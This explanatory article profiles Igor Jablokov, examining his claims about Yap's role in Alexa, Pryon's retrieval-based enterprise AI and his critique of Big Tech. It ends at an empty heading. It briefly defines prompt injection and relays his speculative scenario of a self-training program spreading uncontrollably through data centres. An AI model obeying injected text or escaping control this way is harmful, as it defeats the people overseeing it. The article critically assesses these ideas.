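# Igor Jablokov on trustworthy enterprise AI and national security

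## From IBM to Yap, and what Yap contributed to Alexa

Igor Jablokov is a North Carolina technology entrepreneur who has worked on speech recognition and AI since the early 2000s. He led an AI group at IBM and co-founded the speech-recognition company Yap, which Amazon bought in 2011. In 2017 he founded Pryon, whose software uses an organisation's documents to answer questions. He believes that AI for serious work must be accurate, that people must be able to trace its answers to their sources, and that the customer must keep control of the system and the data.

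Jablokov worries most about large language models, AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text and produce text in reply to a prompt. These models hallucinate, meaning that they produce fluent statements that are false or have no support in their sources. In a 2025 interview on Triangle Tweener Talks, a podcast about North Carolina startups, he gave contract negotiation and medical diagnosis as examples of cases where the user needs to know why the machine gives the answer it does. His Potomac Institute biography, *Igor Jablokov*, adds that people should give an AI system more authority only as it proves itself over time, and that the person who makes the decision stays accountable.

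People listen to Jablokov partly because of his record. Conference biographies say that his company, Yap, became the foundation of Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, and that his team at IBM built a forerunner of Watson, the company's question-answering system. These claims come mostly from Jablokov himself, and some are better supported than others.

Jablokov joined IBM in Charlotte in 1996, took over its AI group in 2002 and left to start Yap with his brother Victor in 2006. He is now chairman of Pryon, which he founded. A 2025 profile in Business North Carolina and Pryon's own page, *Chris Mahl*, both list Mahl as the company's chief executive.

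### The IBM group and Watson

The IBM group worked on getting computers to understand speech, using methods Jablokov describes on the podcast as statistical. Engineers chose by hand which features of a sound the program should measure, imitating the human ear. They combined these features with a language model made of bigrams and trigrams, which are counts of how often particular sequences of two or three words occur. When a sound was ambiguous, the program gave more weight to the word that more often followed the previous ones. Older systems could recognize only a fixed list of expected phrases, such as the dates and cities a caller might give an airline.

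The group tested early assistants in public places. At a Miami children's hospital, staff could start and stop surgical timers by voice. Students at Wake Forest University could ask where the shuttle bus was or whether a washing machine was free.

Jablokov calls this work "the baby version of Watson". According to the Aspen Security Forum's *Igor Jablokov*, a speaker biography, he led the team behind Watson's precursor. UNC Charlotte's *Igor Jablokov* credits the team with designing that precursor and developing the first multimodal web browser, which accepts speech as well as typing. Business North Carolina lists Watson itself among his IBM projects.

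Public accounts of Watson trace it to an earlier question-answering program, not to a speech group in the Carolinas. David Ferrucci's group at IBM Research built it, starting from PIQUANT, a program the same laboratory had developed. Watson became famous in 2011 by beating two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and its hard problem was to find and rank candidate answers in a large store of text. It received the clues as text and did not listen to the host. IBM did later sell speech recognition under the Watson brand, so "precursor" may be fair in the loose sense that some ideas from an earlier IBM attempt at a talking assistant were reused under that name. Jablokov's word is the only evidence that the work was a precursor to the machine that won the quiz show.

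### What Yap did

By Jablokov's account, IBM was cutting back on this kind of AI because it saw no business case, but he thought it would be big. He first pitched investors a "multimodal portal", much like today's AI assistants, which would accept any kind of input and return any kind of output. They did not understand it, but one after another they asked whether he could transcribe recordings for companies they had already invested in: a voicemail service, a firm that analysed phone calls, a search company. He kept agreeing, and Yap became a transcription service that other companies' software could call over the internet.

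In outline, a phone or a voicemail system sent a recording to Yap's servers. There, an acoustic model matched stretches of sound to units of speech, a lexicon matched those units to words, and a language model picked the most likely sequence of words. The text then went back to the phone. Yap ran this on its own machines and rented extra capacity from Amazon's cloud for the two busiest hours of the day. Jablokov suspects that Amazon first noticed Yap through those daily spikes, though he concedes nobody has confirmed it.

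Yap's transcription was automatic, which was a selling point at the time. *Amazon Unbound* (2021), Brad Stone's history of Amazon based partly on interviews with the Alexa team, singles out Yap for transcribing speech without a hidden workforce of low-paid human typists.

Jablokov claims that Yap had almost 50 million users and dozens of corporate customers, including Sprint and Microsoft. Press reports from 2011 describe something much smaller. The Next Web's *Amazon snaps up speech tech firm Yap* (2011) reports that Yap's voicemail-to-text service never left private beta. The two accounts probably describe different products, since the beta was Yap's own consumer app and most people whose voicemails Yap transcribed would have been phone company customers. Jablokov says phone companies bought the service because subscribers who had it were half as likely to leave, and that they would have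 bought Tetris if it had the same effect. His explanation is plausible, but he is the only source for the 50 million figure.

Jablokov says Yap raised about $12 million, roughly $10 million in shares and $2 million in loans. That total includes a $6.5 million round in 2008, led by SunBridge Partners. Business North Carolina reports that Amazon also invested before it bought Yap. Jablokov says his first investor and board member was one of Amazon's founding executives, who was then living in Charlotte, so the magazine may have confused that executive's investment with one by Amazon.

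### A sale that nobody announced

Jablokov did not want to sell Yap, but after several rounds of funding he held only a minority of the shares, and his investors, whose other companies had suffered in the 2008 downturn, wanted their money. Microsoft made what he considered a low offer, the speech company Nuance was interested, and Google, he says, tried to make him sign on the spot in New York. Yap met Amazon at the smallest of three conferences in the same week of early 2011. On the day the deal closed, he recalls, Yap had $14,000 in the bank and a payroll due that would have bankrupted it.

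The deal closed on 8 September 2011, according to a legal filing cited by Boulton (2011) in the trade publication eWeek. Neither company announced it. Yap shut its voicemail service on 20 October, and Justin Ruckman, a Charlotte blogger looking for the reason, found a US Securities and Exchange Commission filing in which Yap merged with a company called Dion Acquisition Sub. The filing did not name Amazon, but Dion's address was 410 Terry Avenue in Seattle, which was an Amazon building, as MacRumors noted in *Amazon Preparing to Take on Apple's Siri with Acquisition of Speech Recognition*. The merged company went back to the name Yap Inc., according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is Amazon looking to take on Siri with takeover of Yap?* (2011).

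Amazon did not return calls. In Speech Technology Magazine's *Amazon Not Yapping About Yap*, analysts guessed that Amazon might use Yap's technology in a Kindle Fire tablet with a microphone, or perhaps a phone, but nobody in the article suggested a loudspeaker.

Stone puts the price at around $25 million. Jablokov gives no figure but says that some investors made more than ten times their money. Both can be true, but only if those investors bought very early and very cheaply. With about $10 million of equity in the company, a $25 million sale returns less than two and a half times the investment on average.

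### Was it Amazon's first AI acquisition?

The Aspen Security Forum and UNC Charlotte biographies call Yap Amazon's first AI-related acquisition. Hypepotamus, a news site covering startups in the American Southeast, calls it the "first AI-focused acquisition". Stone writes that Yap was the first company Amazon bought, but he means the first in its search for speech startups to speed up the Alexa project.

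Taken more broadly, the claim is false under any ordinary definition of AI, which includes image recognition as well as speech recognition. In 2009, Amazon's search subsidiary A9 bought SnapTell, a startup that identified products from photographs.

On the podcast, Jablokov stretches the claim to the whole industry, saying the Yap sale began Big Tech's AI acquisitions. He compares it with Google's later purchase of a company owned by Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer. But Apple had bought Siri, the startup behind its voice assistant, in April 2010, seventeen months before the Yap sale, for a rumoured $200 million, according to AppleInsider's report on the Yap deal. If the rumour was right, that was about eight times Yap's price.

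### How much of Alexa came from Yap

The podcast host suggests that Jablokov basically wrote the technology that powers Alexa, and Jablokov agrees. Stone's account matches this on the point that matters most to Yap's engineers but differs on nearly every other.

The idea for the device came from inside Amazon. On 4 January 2011, eight months before the sale, Jeff Bezos emailed colleagues that Amazon should build a $20 device "with its brains in the cloud" that people would control entirely by voice. He then sketched it on a whiteboard for Greg Hart, the executive who later ran the project. Hart's team was in a hurry and looked for startups to buy. It tested candidates by asking them to make the Kindle book catalogue searchable by voice, then studied their methods and results. It would not tell Yap's executives what the work was for.

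After the purchase, Amazon dismissed Yap's founders and discarded much of its technology. It kept the speech scientists in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and started a new research office near MIT with them. They learned what they were building only when they flew to Seattle and met in a locked room with the blinds closed. Half of them rolled their eyes, according to Jeff Adams, Yap's head of research. The device had to understand someone speaking from as far as 32 feet away, despite background noise and echoes, and most experts thought this was not yet possible. Yap had worked on voicemail and phone calls, where people speak close to the microphone. Adams told Hart that the goals were unrealistic, and was told to hire more people and take as long as necessary.

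Stone is clear that the Yap engineers then helped develop the part of Alexa that turns a customer's words into something a computer can read. But an assistant also has to work out an answer and speak it aloud, and for those parts Amazon went to other companies:

| Company | What it brought to Alexa |
|---|---|
| Yap (Charlotte, bought 2011) | Engineers who helped build the speech recognition |
| Ivona (Gdańsk, bought after Yap) | Computer-generated speech that resembled a human voice |
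| Evi (Britain, bought 2012) | Technology from a voice-activated search app |

Evi's contribution has independent support. Fortune (2022), in an article about a later startup by Evi's founder, William Tunstall-Pedoe, reports that Amazon's Echo speakers incorporate technology that he helped develop there. Statements about Yap are at least as direct, but they accompany interviews with Jablokov or appear in his biographies. Business North Carolina calls Yap's voice system the basis of Alexa, and the episode notes of Triangle Tweener Talks say that Jablokov and his team at Yap developed Alexa's foundation. Neither gives evidence beyond his own account. The UNC Charlotte biography calls Yap's *inventions* the nucleus of Alexa, Echo and Fire TV. All three claims are hard to reconcile with Amazon throwing away much of the technology. The older wording in Hypepotamus, that Yap's research *team* formed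 the nucleus of the Echo research team, is better because it matches almost exactly what Stone found.

Jablokov's personal role in Alexa looks small. He says that he helped write "the strategic plan for it" and then immediately moved on to a fellowship. If "it" means the absorption of Yap into Amazon, this fits Stone's account well enough. If "it" means Alexa, it is hard to see how he could have planned the product when Amazon was hiding what it was from Yap's executives. His real contribution came earlier, when he built a company of about twenty people that was good enough at automatic transcription for Amazon to want it.

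### Siri, and the name Pryon

Business North Carolina also says Yap's system was the basis of Apple's Siri, but offers no evidence. The claim probably comes from a story Jablokov tells on the podcast. He says Yap was secretly working with Apple on Siri before the iPhone came out, after he had met an iPod engineering team near Charlotte airport and recruited people from those circles.

The dates do not fit the claim that Yap's work was the basis of Siri. The iPhone went on sale in 2007, and Apple acquired Siri in 2010 by buying a company that already had an iPhone app under that name. Stone reports that Apple licensed Siri's speech recognition technology from Nuance. In the same interview, Jablokov says Siri did not exist yet when he made his early pitches to investors. Yap may well have done some voice work with Apple engineers around 2007, and a young speech company could reasonably keep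 that quiet, but such work would fall far short of being the basis of Siri.

According to some accounts, Yap was earlier called Pryon, the name of Jablokov's present company. Jablokov says Pryon was Amazon's code name for Alexa and that he reused it in 2017. Stone, however, gives the project's code name as Doppler, which an Amazon engineering manager coined from its first label, Project D.

The name of an Amazon program may reconcile the last two versions. The program that listens for the word "Alexa" on small devices is called PryonLite, so Amazon evidently used the name Pryon for its speech-recognition software and Doppler for the whole project. Jablokov would then be right that the name comes from inside Alexa and wrong only about how much of Alexa it covered. Little supports the version in which Yap was once called Pryon. Jablokov says the brothers settled on "Yap" during a trademark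 search, when Victor's dog barked.

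## How Pryon ties AI answers to an organisation's own documents

Jablokov says Pryon began in 2017 with a dream in which Alexa, Siri, Microsoft's Cortana and Watson were all talking to him at once. He woke up, sketched a design that would make such assistants work as a team, and tried to give it away to friends at Amazon and IBM. When a friend at Cisco offered to buy it, he decided to build it himself. With the resulting product, an employee asks a question in ordinary language, the software looks for the answer in the organisation's own files, and the employee can open the page the answer came from.

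Engineers call this technique retrieval-augmented generation. The software finds relevant passages in a chosen set of documents, and a language model bases its answer on those passages. Without them, the model can use only what it learned from its training data, which ends at some date and rarely includes a company's internal manuals.

### From files to an answer

Pryon's process starts with ingestion, which turns an organisation's files, scans and recordings into text that a computer can search. This is difficult because much of a company's knowledge is in scanned tables, wiring diagrams and handwritten notes. VentureBeat, reporting on the launch of Pryon's Retrieval Engine in May 2024, describes software that reads text from all of these, labels the parts of videos and removes clutter. The results go into one searchable "collection".

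Systems like this usually cut long documents into short passages. If a bad cut puts a table of settings in one passage and the name of the machine in another, a search may return the right kind of number for the wrong machine. Pryon's product page *Enterprise Memory for Agentic AI* lists bad cuts among the reasons that AI projects stall, along with software that fails on tables without warning and folders full of duplicate or outdated files.

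To retrieve relevant passages, the software next converts the question into an embedding, a list of numbers that work like coordinates, with texts of similar meaning close together. It then looks for the stored passages closest to the question. According to Pryon's *Accurate and Speedy Data Retrieval*, the software also tries synonyms and attempts to resolve ambiguous wording. VentureBeat reports that three of Pryon's own models then rank the results.

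Ambiguous questions are a bigger problem than they look. In a February 2025 interview with Ian Krietzberg, host of the podcast The Deep View: Conversations, Jablokov imagines someone asking how many ice cream cones the company sold when it was 73 degrees out. The software has to work out whether this person runs one shop or the whole chain, whether sorbet counts, which period they mean and whether they are allowed to see the figures. It also needs a source of weather data.

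The last step is to produce the answer. In its funding announcement, Pryon (2023) says the software can either quote a passage word for word or have a language model summarise what the search found, with citations in both cases. Quoting prevents the model from misstating the passage, though the software may still pick the wrong one. A summary is more useful when several documents each hold part of the answer, but the model can drop a condition or add a detail. Jablokov tells Krietzberg that Pryon uses the language model only for the language, while the substance comes from the customer's documents. That is a sensible aim, but it can't guarantee that every summary is faithful.

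Attribution links an answer to the exact passage it came from. In an interview reproduced in AUS AI Hub's *Igor Jablokov, Pryon*, Jablokov explains that a user can tap an answer to open the source page with the passage highlighted. He cares about this because people trust other people and not technology, as he told Pierce (2024) in *Founders Forum*. He therefore wants users to see who wrote the document behind an answer.

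Jablokov also tells Krietzberg that Pryon "practically invented" retrieval-augmented generation. That overstates its role. As NVIDIA's *From RAG to Richness* recounts, Douwe Kiela's team at Facebook introduced the technique in a 2020 paper, and Watson was already finding quiz answers in stored text nine years earlier. Jablokov does seem to have been early, though. Robbie Allen, another North Carolina entrepreneur, told Business North Carolina that he remembers Jablokov describing the basic idea, a language system on top of a company's databases, when Jablokov first began to talk about it. A commentary in Fortune (2025) calls the technique a staple of enterprise AI, so Pryon now has to compete on how well it carries out each step.

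### Who sees what, and where the software runs

Pryon keeps each document's existing permissions when it ingests the document, as Jablokov explains in SiliconANGLE's *The historical roots, present challenges and future possibilities of AI* (2023). Someone who may not open a file should therefore get no answers from it. Without such controls, a system that reads every file in a company could tell any employee what the boss earns. Pryon's software can also restrict answers by the user's location. Pryon's *Three key takeaways* lists the lack of per-user controls as one of the faults of consumer AI tools at work.

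Customers can run Pryon in a shared public cloud, in a private cloud, or on their own machines (on-premises). VentureBeat adds that it can run on "air-gapped" machines, which have no connection to outside networks. On Triangle Tweener Talks, Jablokov says the software can answer questions using ordinary x86 processors, without the expensive graphics chips that most AI needs. If so, running it on-premises would be much cheaper.

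Running the software on-premises keeps documents away from the supplier. It does not make the answers more accurate, and the customer has to maintain and secure the machines.

Some customers in energy, manufacturing and healthcare have supervisors review the guidance and give it what Jablokov calls "a badge of approval" before it reaches technicians. This review fits his view that the person who makes the decision stays accountable, but it takes time. It probably makes most sense for guidance that many people will reuse or that could lead to an injury if it were wrong.

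### Four tests

Jablokov says on Triangle Tweener Talks that enterprise AI must balance accuracy, scale, security and speed, "the four things that our chair sits on". He doesn't elaborate, but the image suggests that software for a hospital or a power plant needs all four. If the answers are unreliable, staff have to redo the research. If the software works on a thousand documents but not on a million, it fails the organisations that most need help searching. A leak of confidential files would rule it out however good its answers were, and a technician who has to wait too long will ask a colleague instead.

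In BetaNews' *How AI is set to democratize information*, Jablokov says Pryon handles millions of pages and thousands of users at once. He says answers typically take less than a second, and setup can take as little as two weeks. He wants a nurse or a lawyer to get the answer and leave, whereas he says the makers of consumer apps want people to stay as long as possible.

The four goals have to be balanced because improving one can weaken another. Checking an answer a second time makes it slower, and a customer who keeps everything on-premises has fewer models to choose from. Jablokov's solution is to build every layer in-house, as Apple does with the iPhone. He says this gives the best results on all four goals. But he also tells BetaNews that customers can choose a public language model instead of one of Pryon's, in which case another company has built the part that writes the answer.

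### A technician asks for a setting

An invented example shows where this process can go wrong. A technician asks how tightly to fasten the bolts on a pump cover, the sort of lookup Pryon advertises to energy companies. The current manual gives 55 newton-metres and an outdated one gives 40. A third manual, which the technician isn't authorised to open, gives 70 for a modified version of the pump.

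If all goes well, the permission check removes the restricted manual, the search ranks the current manual above the old one, and the model answers "55 newton-metres". The technician taps the answer and sees the number on the page. Ranking the manuals is the hard part because the old and new versions probably share nearly every word, which makes their embeddings almost identical. Unless the software uses the revision date to tell them apart, somebody has to remove the old manual. Administrators can update a collection in real time without help from the IT department, according to Pryon, but they still have to remember to do it.

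Now suppose that retrieval finds the right passage 95% of the time and that the model then reports it faithfully 97% of the time. These rates are also invented. Multiplying them gives 0.95 × 0.97 = 0.9215, so about 92% of answers are right. Out of 10,000 answers, 785 are wrong: 500 because the search found the wrong passage, and 285 because the model misreported the right one. (This assumes that a wrong passage always produces a wrong answer.)

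Anyone who opens the source can spot the 285 errors, because the answer disagrees with the highlighted page. But if technicians open the source for one answer in five, they will catch about 57 of them. In the other 500 errors, the page and the answer usually agree, because the model used the wrong passage and reproduced its content accurately.

| What goes wrong | Answer | Highlighted page | Can the technician tell? |
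|---|---|---|---|
| Ingestion misreads a scanned number | 65 | Current manual: 55 | Yes, by looking at the page |
| The model misreports the passage | 50 | Current manual: 55 | Yes, by looking at the page |
| The search picks the old manual | 40 | Old manual: 40 | Only by noticing the revision date |
| The pump is the modified version | 55 | Current manual: 55 | Not from the page |

The modified pump is the most awkward case because every part of the system works as designed, yet the permission rule hides the one manual the technician needs. A supervisor who can read that manual could catch the mistake, which is the best argument for human approval. The software could also warn that restricted material exists, although some organisations treat even a document's existence as secret.

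Quoting passages word for word would get rid of the 285 misreported answers but leave the 500.

Attribution also doesn't help much when the document itself is false, because the technician who opens the page will find the same false information there. A related danger is prompt injection, in which a model wrongly treats text hidden in a document or message as an instruction. Pryon's *Three key takeaways* presents this as a risk of consumer tools, but it exists in any system that feeds documents to a language model. A small, vetted collection is safer than one that takes in email from strangers.

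### How similar systems do in independent tests

The best-known test comes from law. In *Hallucination-Free?* (Journal of Empirical Legal Studies, 2025), Magesh, Surani, Dahl and colleagues put just over 200 questions to three commercial research tools that use retrieval and, for comparison, to GPT-4 without retrieval. They fixed their method in advance and included questions about particular courts and dates, as well as questions with a false assumption built in. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it.

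Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on more than 17% of the questions, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about 33%, and GPT-4 on 43%. Retrieval helped, but even the better tools made about twice as many errors as the hypothetical system above. A low hallucination rate also did not guarantee useful answers, as Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers, or none, to more than 60% of the questions.

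One of the errors, like the superseded manual, involved an outdated source. When asked about abortion law, Lexis+ AI gave the standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The tool described a real case correctly, but the case was no longer law.

These rates probably overstate what a company would see with its own manuals. Some of the questions were meant to mislead, and case law is an enormous collection in which later documents often cancel earlier ones. Pump manuals should be easier to work with, though perhaps not if they are badly kept.

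Studies of citations in other fields also found many errors. Wu, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, checked seven language models on 800 medical questions. Even for GPT-4o with web search, the cited sources failed to support about 30% of statements, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement. The model was searching the open web, which is harder than searching Pryon's closed collections, but users could easily have taken its links as proof.

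Wallat, Heuss, de Rijke and colleagues (2025) describe a subtler problem in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, which is that a model may answer from its training and then cite a passage that happens to agree. Up to 57% of the citations in their experiment were of this kind. This matters little to a technician while the number is right, but it becomes a problem if the manual changes and the model keeps giving the old number from its training.

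Missing documents also cause errors. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang, Ferng and colleagues, 2025) found that when the retrieved passages did not contain the answer, stronger models often answered wrongly instead of declining. Gemma, one of Google's smaller models, gave wrong answers about 10% of the time with no passages and about 66% of the time with inadequate ones. A failed search can therefore be more dangerous than no search, so it is important that Pryon tries to detect questions its collection cannot answer.

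Newer models make fewer mistakes. OpenAI (2025), in *Introducing GPT-5*, reported that GPT-5's answers were about 45% less likely to contain a factual error than GPT-4o's when web search was on. Later that year, the testing company Vals AI tested ChatGPT and three specialist tools on 200 legal research questions. All four scored about 80% for accuracy, compared with about 70% for practising lawyers. Neither Lexis nor Westlaw took part, and the questions differed from those in the Stanford study, so the results do not show how far the tools in that study have improved.

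Models have become much stronger since then. A stronger model should misreport fewer passages and may detect contradictions between two manuals if the search returns both, but it still cannot use a manual that nobody uploaded.

### Pryon's own accuracy figures

Nobody outside Pryon appears to have published a test of its accuracy. In 2023, Jablokov claimed in Leaders' *An AI Knowledge Platform* that it was more than 90% accurate on the first day of use, and he later gave BetaNews a similar figure. Pryon promises "95%+ recall, faithfulness, and relevance out of the box" in *Future-proof your product with AI*. Recall is the share of relevant passages that the search finds, and faithfulness is how closely the answer follows them.

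The two claims are roughly consistent, since 95% of 95% is about 90%. But neither comes with the test questions, the documents or the rule for marking an answer correct, so buyers can't compare them with the legal results. Pryon won an AI Breakthrough Award in 2025, according to TechIntelPro, whose article repeats the company's figures. Buyers would learn more by testing Pryon on a few hundred questions that their own experts have already answered, including some about superseded manuals.

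### Customers, money and the move to agents

Pryon lists Dell, Nvidia, Westinghouse, Corning Credit Union and the World Economic Forum as customers, and also sells to US defence agencies. The Air Force Research Lab uses Pryon for "Polly the Policy Bot", a chatbot that answers staff questions about regulations, according to Carahsoft's *Pryon Solutions for the Public Sector*. Jablokov says most of Pryon's work is white-labelled, meaning it runs inside products that carry another company's name.

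In *Lessons from a Pioneer*, a 2023 podcast interview, Jablokov gives a customer example from nuclear power. He says an energy company, which he does not name, had spent years and millions of dollars trying to build an AI for its maintenance technicians, and that Pryon had one in production in five business days.

Chris Mahl told VentureBeat about another customer, also unnamed, that put 400,000 technical documents into Pryon for 5,000 users. In *A global technology company deflects 70,000+ support questions annually*, Pryon counts questions that never reached the company's support staff. These figures are good evidence that people use the product but weaker evidence that it is accurate, because someone who believes a wrong answer doesn't call support either.

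Pryon raised $4.5 million in late 2018 and $20 million in 2019, according to Voicebot's *Igor Jablokov CEO of Pryon on Custom Voice Assistants for the Enterprise*. In September 2023 it announced another $100 million, led by Thomas Tull's US Innovative Technology Fund. These rounds total $124.5 million, but the host of Triangle Tweener Talks puts the total at more than $160 million. Jablokov says Tull's fund also made a convertible investment, one that later turns into shares, in 2022, which may explain part of the difference. In early 2025 he expected to raise another round that year. Pryon then had about 100 employees and, according to Business North Carolina, was on course to pass $10 million in annual revenue within its first decade.

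The company has since changed its pitch and now sells an "Enterprise Memory Layer" for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. In Computer Weekly's *Pryon*, Mahl argues that a business should keep this memory separate from any one model, so that it can change models without losing the system's stored knowledge of its work. The memory draws on emails and chats as well as formal documents, which gives agents more context but also more unvetted text.

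Agents also weaken the case for attribution, which depends on a person reading the source. If an agent looks up the pump setting and writes it directly into a work order, even the 285 errors that were easy to catch can go through, unless the customer has someone check the order before the technician starts work.

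## The argument that Big Tech is what people should fear

Pryon's sales pitch works best on buyers who would rather not give their documents to the largest technology companies, and Jablokov has often told them why they shouldn't. He made his best-known case in October 2023, on a panel about responsible AI at the CEO Initiative, Fortune magazine's conference for executives, in Washington. He told the audience that they were all afraid "because Big Tech are apex predators."

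### From advertising to AI

In Fortune's video of the panel, Jablokov starts his argument by complaining that nobody can go anywhere without meeting an ad or social media. He predicts a "backlash back to safety", toward content and systems that people trust and can partly control. Confino (2023), in *The founder who sold the startup that would become Amazon’s Alexa*, reports the longer version he gave by phone.

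Jablokov's argument is roughly that advertising rewards the biggest technology companies for collecting data about people. He told Krietzberg that Google builds a profile from a person's searches in order to show more ads. In his account, these companies use their wealth and lobbyists to keep newcomers out. Eventually customers are left with one supplier, so they can't control how many ads they see, quality falls and prices rise. People have lived with such companies for years, and the same ones are now building AI. Jablokov leaves that last step mostly unsaid, but the remark about fear depends on it. He adds that the companies are panicking too, since AI could turn some of them into the next AOL or Yahoo.

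Confino quotes nobody else on the panel, and the video stops while Jablokov is introducing himself, so neither contains a reply to his argument. Jablokov calls a senator who spoke earlier "spot on" and says there is "lower hanging fruit" to deal with before anyone regulates AI.

The surveys in Confino's article show that trust in technology companies was falling before the AI boom that followed ChatGPT's release in late 2022. According to the Public Affairs Council, Americans trusted technology more than any other industry from 2012 to 2017, but it had fallen to fourth by 2018 and sixth by 2021. A Brookings survey found that Facebook, Amazon and Google lost more public confidence between 2018 and 2021 than any other institution. These declines fit Jablokov's explanation, but they don't show that distrust of the companies causes the fear of AI.

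Other evidence suggests that people worry about more than Big Tech. On the day of the panel, the US Federal Trade Commission published a report on what consumers had told it about AI. Their concerns ranged from how companies build the technology to how "third parties" apply it. A third party could be an employer, a landlord or a fraudster, and need not be a large company.

In *The man behind Alexa's voice on what AI can, can't, and shouldn't* (Hoffman, 2023), Jablokov dismissed the idea that AI would take all our jobs as nonsense. Companies want ten times the revenue, he said, but the world can't grow from 8 billion people to 80 billion, so each worker will have to do ten times as much. That protects jobs only if demand grows as fast as output. A clerk who might lose a job to software has reason to worry about the employer, whether or not a Big Tech company sold the software. Jablokov's company,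 Pryon, advertises how many support questions no longer reach a person.

### Five taboos

By early 2025 Jablokov had a more detailed charge sheet. On Triangle Tweener Talks, and again with Krietzberg, he lists five taboos that he says AI companies broke:

1. A non-profit research institute, by which he means OpenAI, set out to become a business.
2. Companies copied protected books, films and images to train their models.
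3. They released software that makes things up, although engineers had always worked to produce predictable results.
4. They let human reviewers, some in overseas contact centres, see what users typed.
5. They encouraged people to see AI as almost divine and to use it for mental health support, and some vulnerable users, he says, killed themselves.

Jablokov blames reviewers' access to customers' private conversations on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people rate a model's answers so that it learns which ones they prefer. A company may choose to use private conversations for this, but the method doesn't require it. He is more convincing when he says that employees leak client files by pasting them into consumer chatbots.

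Most of the list concerns how companies behave and has little to do with their size. OpenAI was a newcomer, while Apple, one of the largest companies in the world, is Jablokov's example of a firm "stepping carefully" into AI. When the podcast host asks about Anthropic, a lab founded by former OpenAI staff, Jablokov says companies fall on a spectrum. In his defence, the newcomers are not very independent. Confino notes that by October 2023 Microsoft had put around $10 billion into OpenAI, and Amazon had just invested $4 billion in Anthropic.

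His explanation for the third taboo raises more problems for the argument. He told Hoffman that OpenAI was terrified of Google's AI lab, DeepMind, while Microsoft was annoyed about Google's search engine, so the two companies did things that computer scientists would normally have refused to do. But if rivalry pushed companies into releasing unreliable software, more competition would not obviously make AI safer. Jablokov is betting that buyers will reward the careful supplier. That could work when the buyer is a power company, which bears the consequences of its own mistakes, but it works less well when the product harms someone who didn't buy it.

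### Some twenty problems, and who owns the words

In an AI News interview that AUS AI Hub reprinted, Jablokov puts the number of serious ethical problems at "almost 20 plus". The reprint has no date, but he is reacting to a "recent" White House order of October 2023, so he probably gave the interview that winter or the following spring. The article names about half of the twenty:

- false answers
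- leaks of private data and intellectual property
- bias and hostile material in training data
- security holes such as prompt injection
- the energy that large models consume

A small company's model can have any of these faults. The supplier's business matters most for private data and copied work, because a company that sells advertising or trains general-purpose models gains from collecting more of both. Pryon has less reason to collect them, since its software answers from files the customer already has.

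Jablokov objects to copying on moral as well as legal grounds. He wants "fair economic exchanges" between AI companies and the people whose work they use, and he compares the present arrangement to the robber barons. For legal support he cites Thomson Reuters' case against a company that used material from Westlaw, its legal research service, to build a competing product. In February 2025 a US court rejected that company's defence of fair use, the rule that permits some copying without permission. Four months later, however, a judge in California ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, although its collection of pirated copies was not. Jablokov's claim on the podcast that "we were never allowed" to copy work in this way therefore reflects the habits of his profession but overstates what the law forbids.

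Pryon also has part of this problem, because it lets customers plug in public language models, some of which learned to write from work used without asking its authors. Attribution credits whoever wrote the pump manual, but not the people whose writing the model learned English from.

He also told Hoffman that companies don't own what generative AI writes for them and therefore "can't put it in production". The claim about ownership is close to right, since US copyright law requires a human author and nobody owns a text that a machine produced alone. But a company can still publish such a text, and it can own whatever its staff add. Jablokov also predicted that AI-written material would fill most of the web by 2030 and damage future models, much as cattle caught mad cow disease from eating cattle. Training a model repeatedly on unfiltered machine output does damage it, but developers have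 learned to select what they use, and models have kept improving.

### Rules, and who writes them

Jablokov wants regulation but expects the largest companies to turn it to their advantage. He told Hoffman that he once asked Hugh McColl, the banker who built up Bank of America, about regulators. McColl replied that banks pay better than regulators and so stay ahead of them. Jablokov added that big companies even like some rules, because the cost of complying keeps new competitors out.

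Still, the editors of Leaders wrote in July 2023 that Jablokov believed in slowing the deployment of AI until principles and protections were in place. In the AI News interview, he argues for new regulatory frameworks and welcomes the White House order as a start. People with no company like Pryon to promote also asked for public control. MIT News' *MIT professor to Congress* reports that the computer scientist Aleksander Mądry told lawmakers in March 2023 that government should not leave the future of AI solely to Big Tech.

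President Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. It required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government and assigned tasks to dozens of federal agencies. The chair of a U.S. House subcommittee, who thought Congress was right to move cautiously, asked, "Why the stampede?" President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Trump later issued his own AI order, but Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted it to go further and make safety testing mandatory.

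On Triangle Tweener Talks, Jablokov describes regulation as the third act in the life of any technology, after an innocent beginning and a period of abuse. He says he invented his tools imagining a hammer in the hands of Jimmy Carter, building houses for the poor, not in those of the murderer Ted Bundy.

### General intelligence, and the person in the garage

The podcast host also asks about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which usually means a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Jablokov calls the companies' claims to be working toward it "nonsense", because AGI "is not going to exist with this type of underlying hardware". When the host presses him, he says nobody understands the root of consciousness and that humans may be quantum computers.

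This argument is weak. AGI is about what a system can do, and a system could do a scientist's job, or cause a disaster, without being conscious. The remark about hardware is also less convincing now, because models running on the same general kind of chips have advanced very quickly since early 2025.

With Krietzberg, he takes the possibility more seriously. He imagines everyone having a digital twin, as if the world's population had doubled to 16 billion. He still doubts that the giants will get to synthetic life by buying more chips, which he compares to an elephant deciding to become a whale. He says they want "synthetic slaves" that sell ads, while a truly intelligent being would care about exploring and asking why. He expects the breakthrough to come from "some lonely person in a little garage" who sets loose a very small program that trains itself. It would spread through the world's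 data centres, ignoring borders and encryption, and nobody could stop it.

If Jablokov is right that the threat could come from someone working in a garage, Big Tech isn't what people should fear most. That person would have no advertising business or lobbyists, and breaking up Google wouldn't stop their program. Jablokov doesn't try to reconcile the two ideas or give evidence for the garage threat, and so far the most capable models have come from organisations with enormous computing budgets. When Krietzberg asks him directly about existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently end its control over its future, he mostly talks about his career.

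### Amodei's reply

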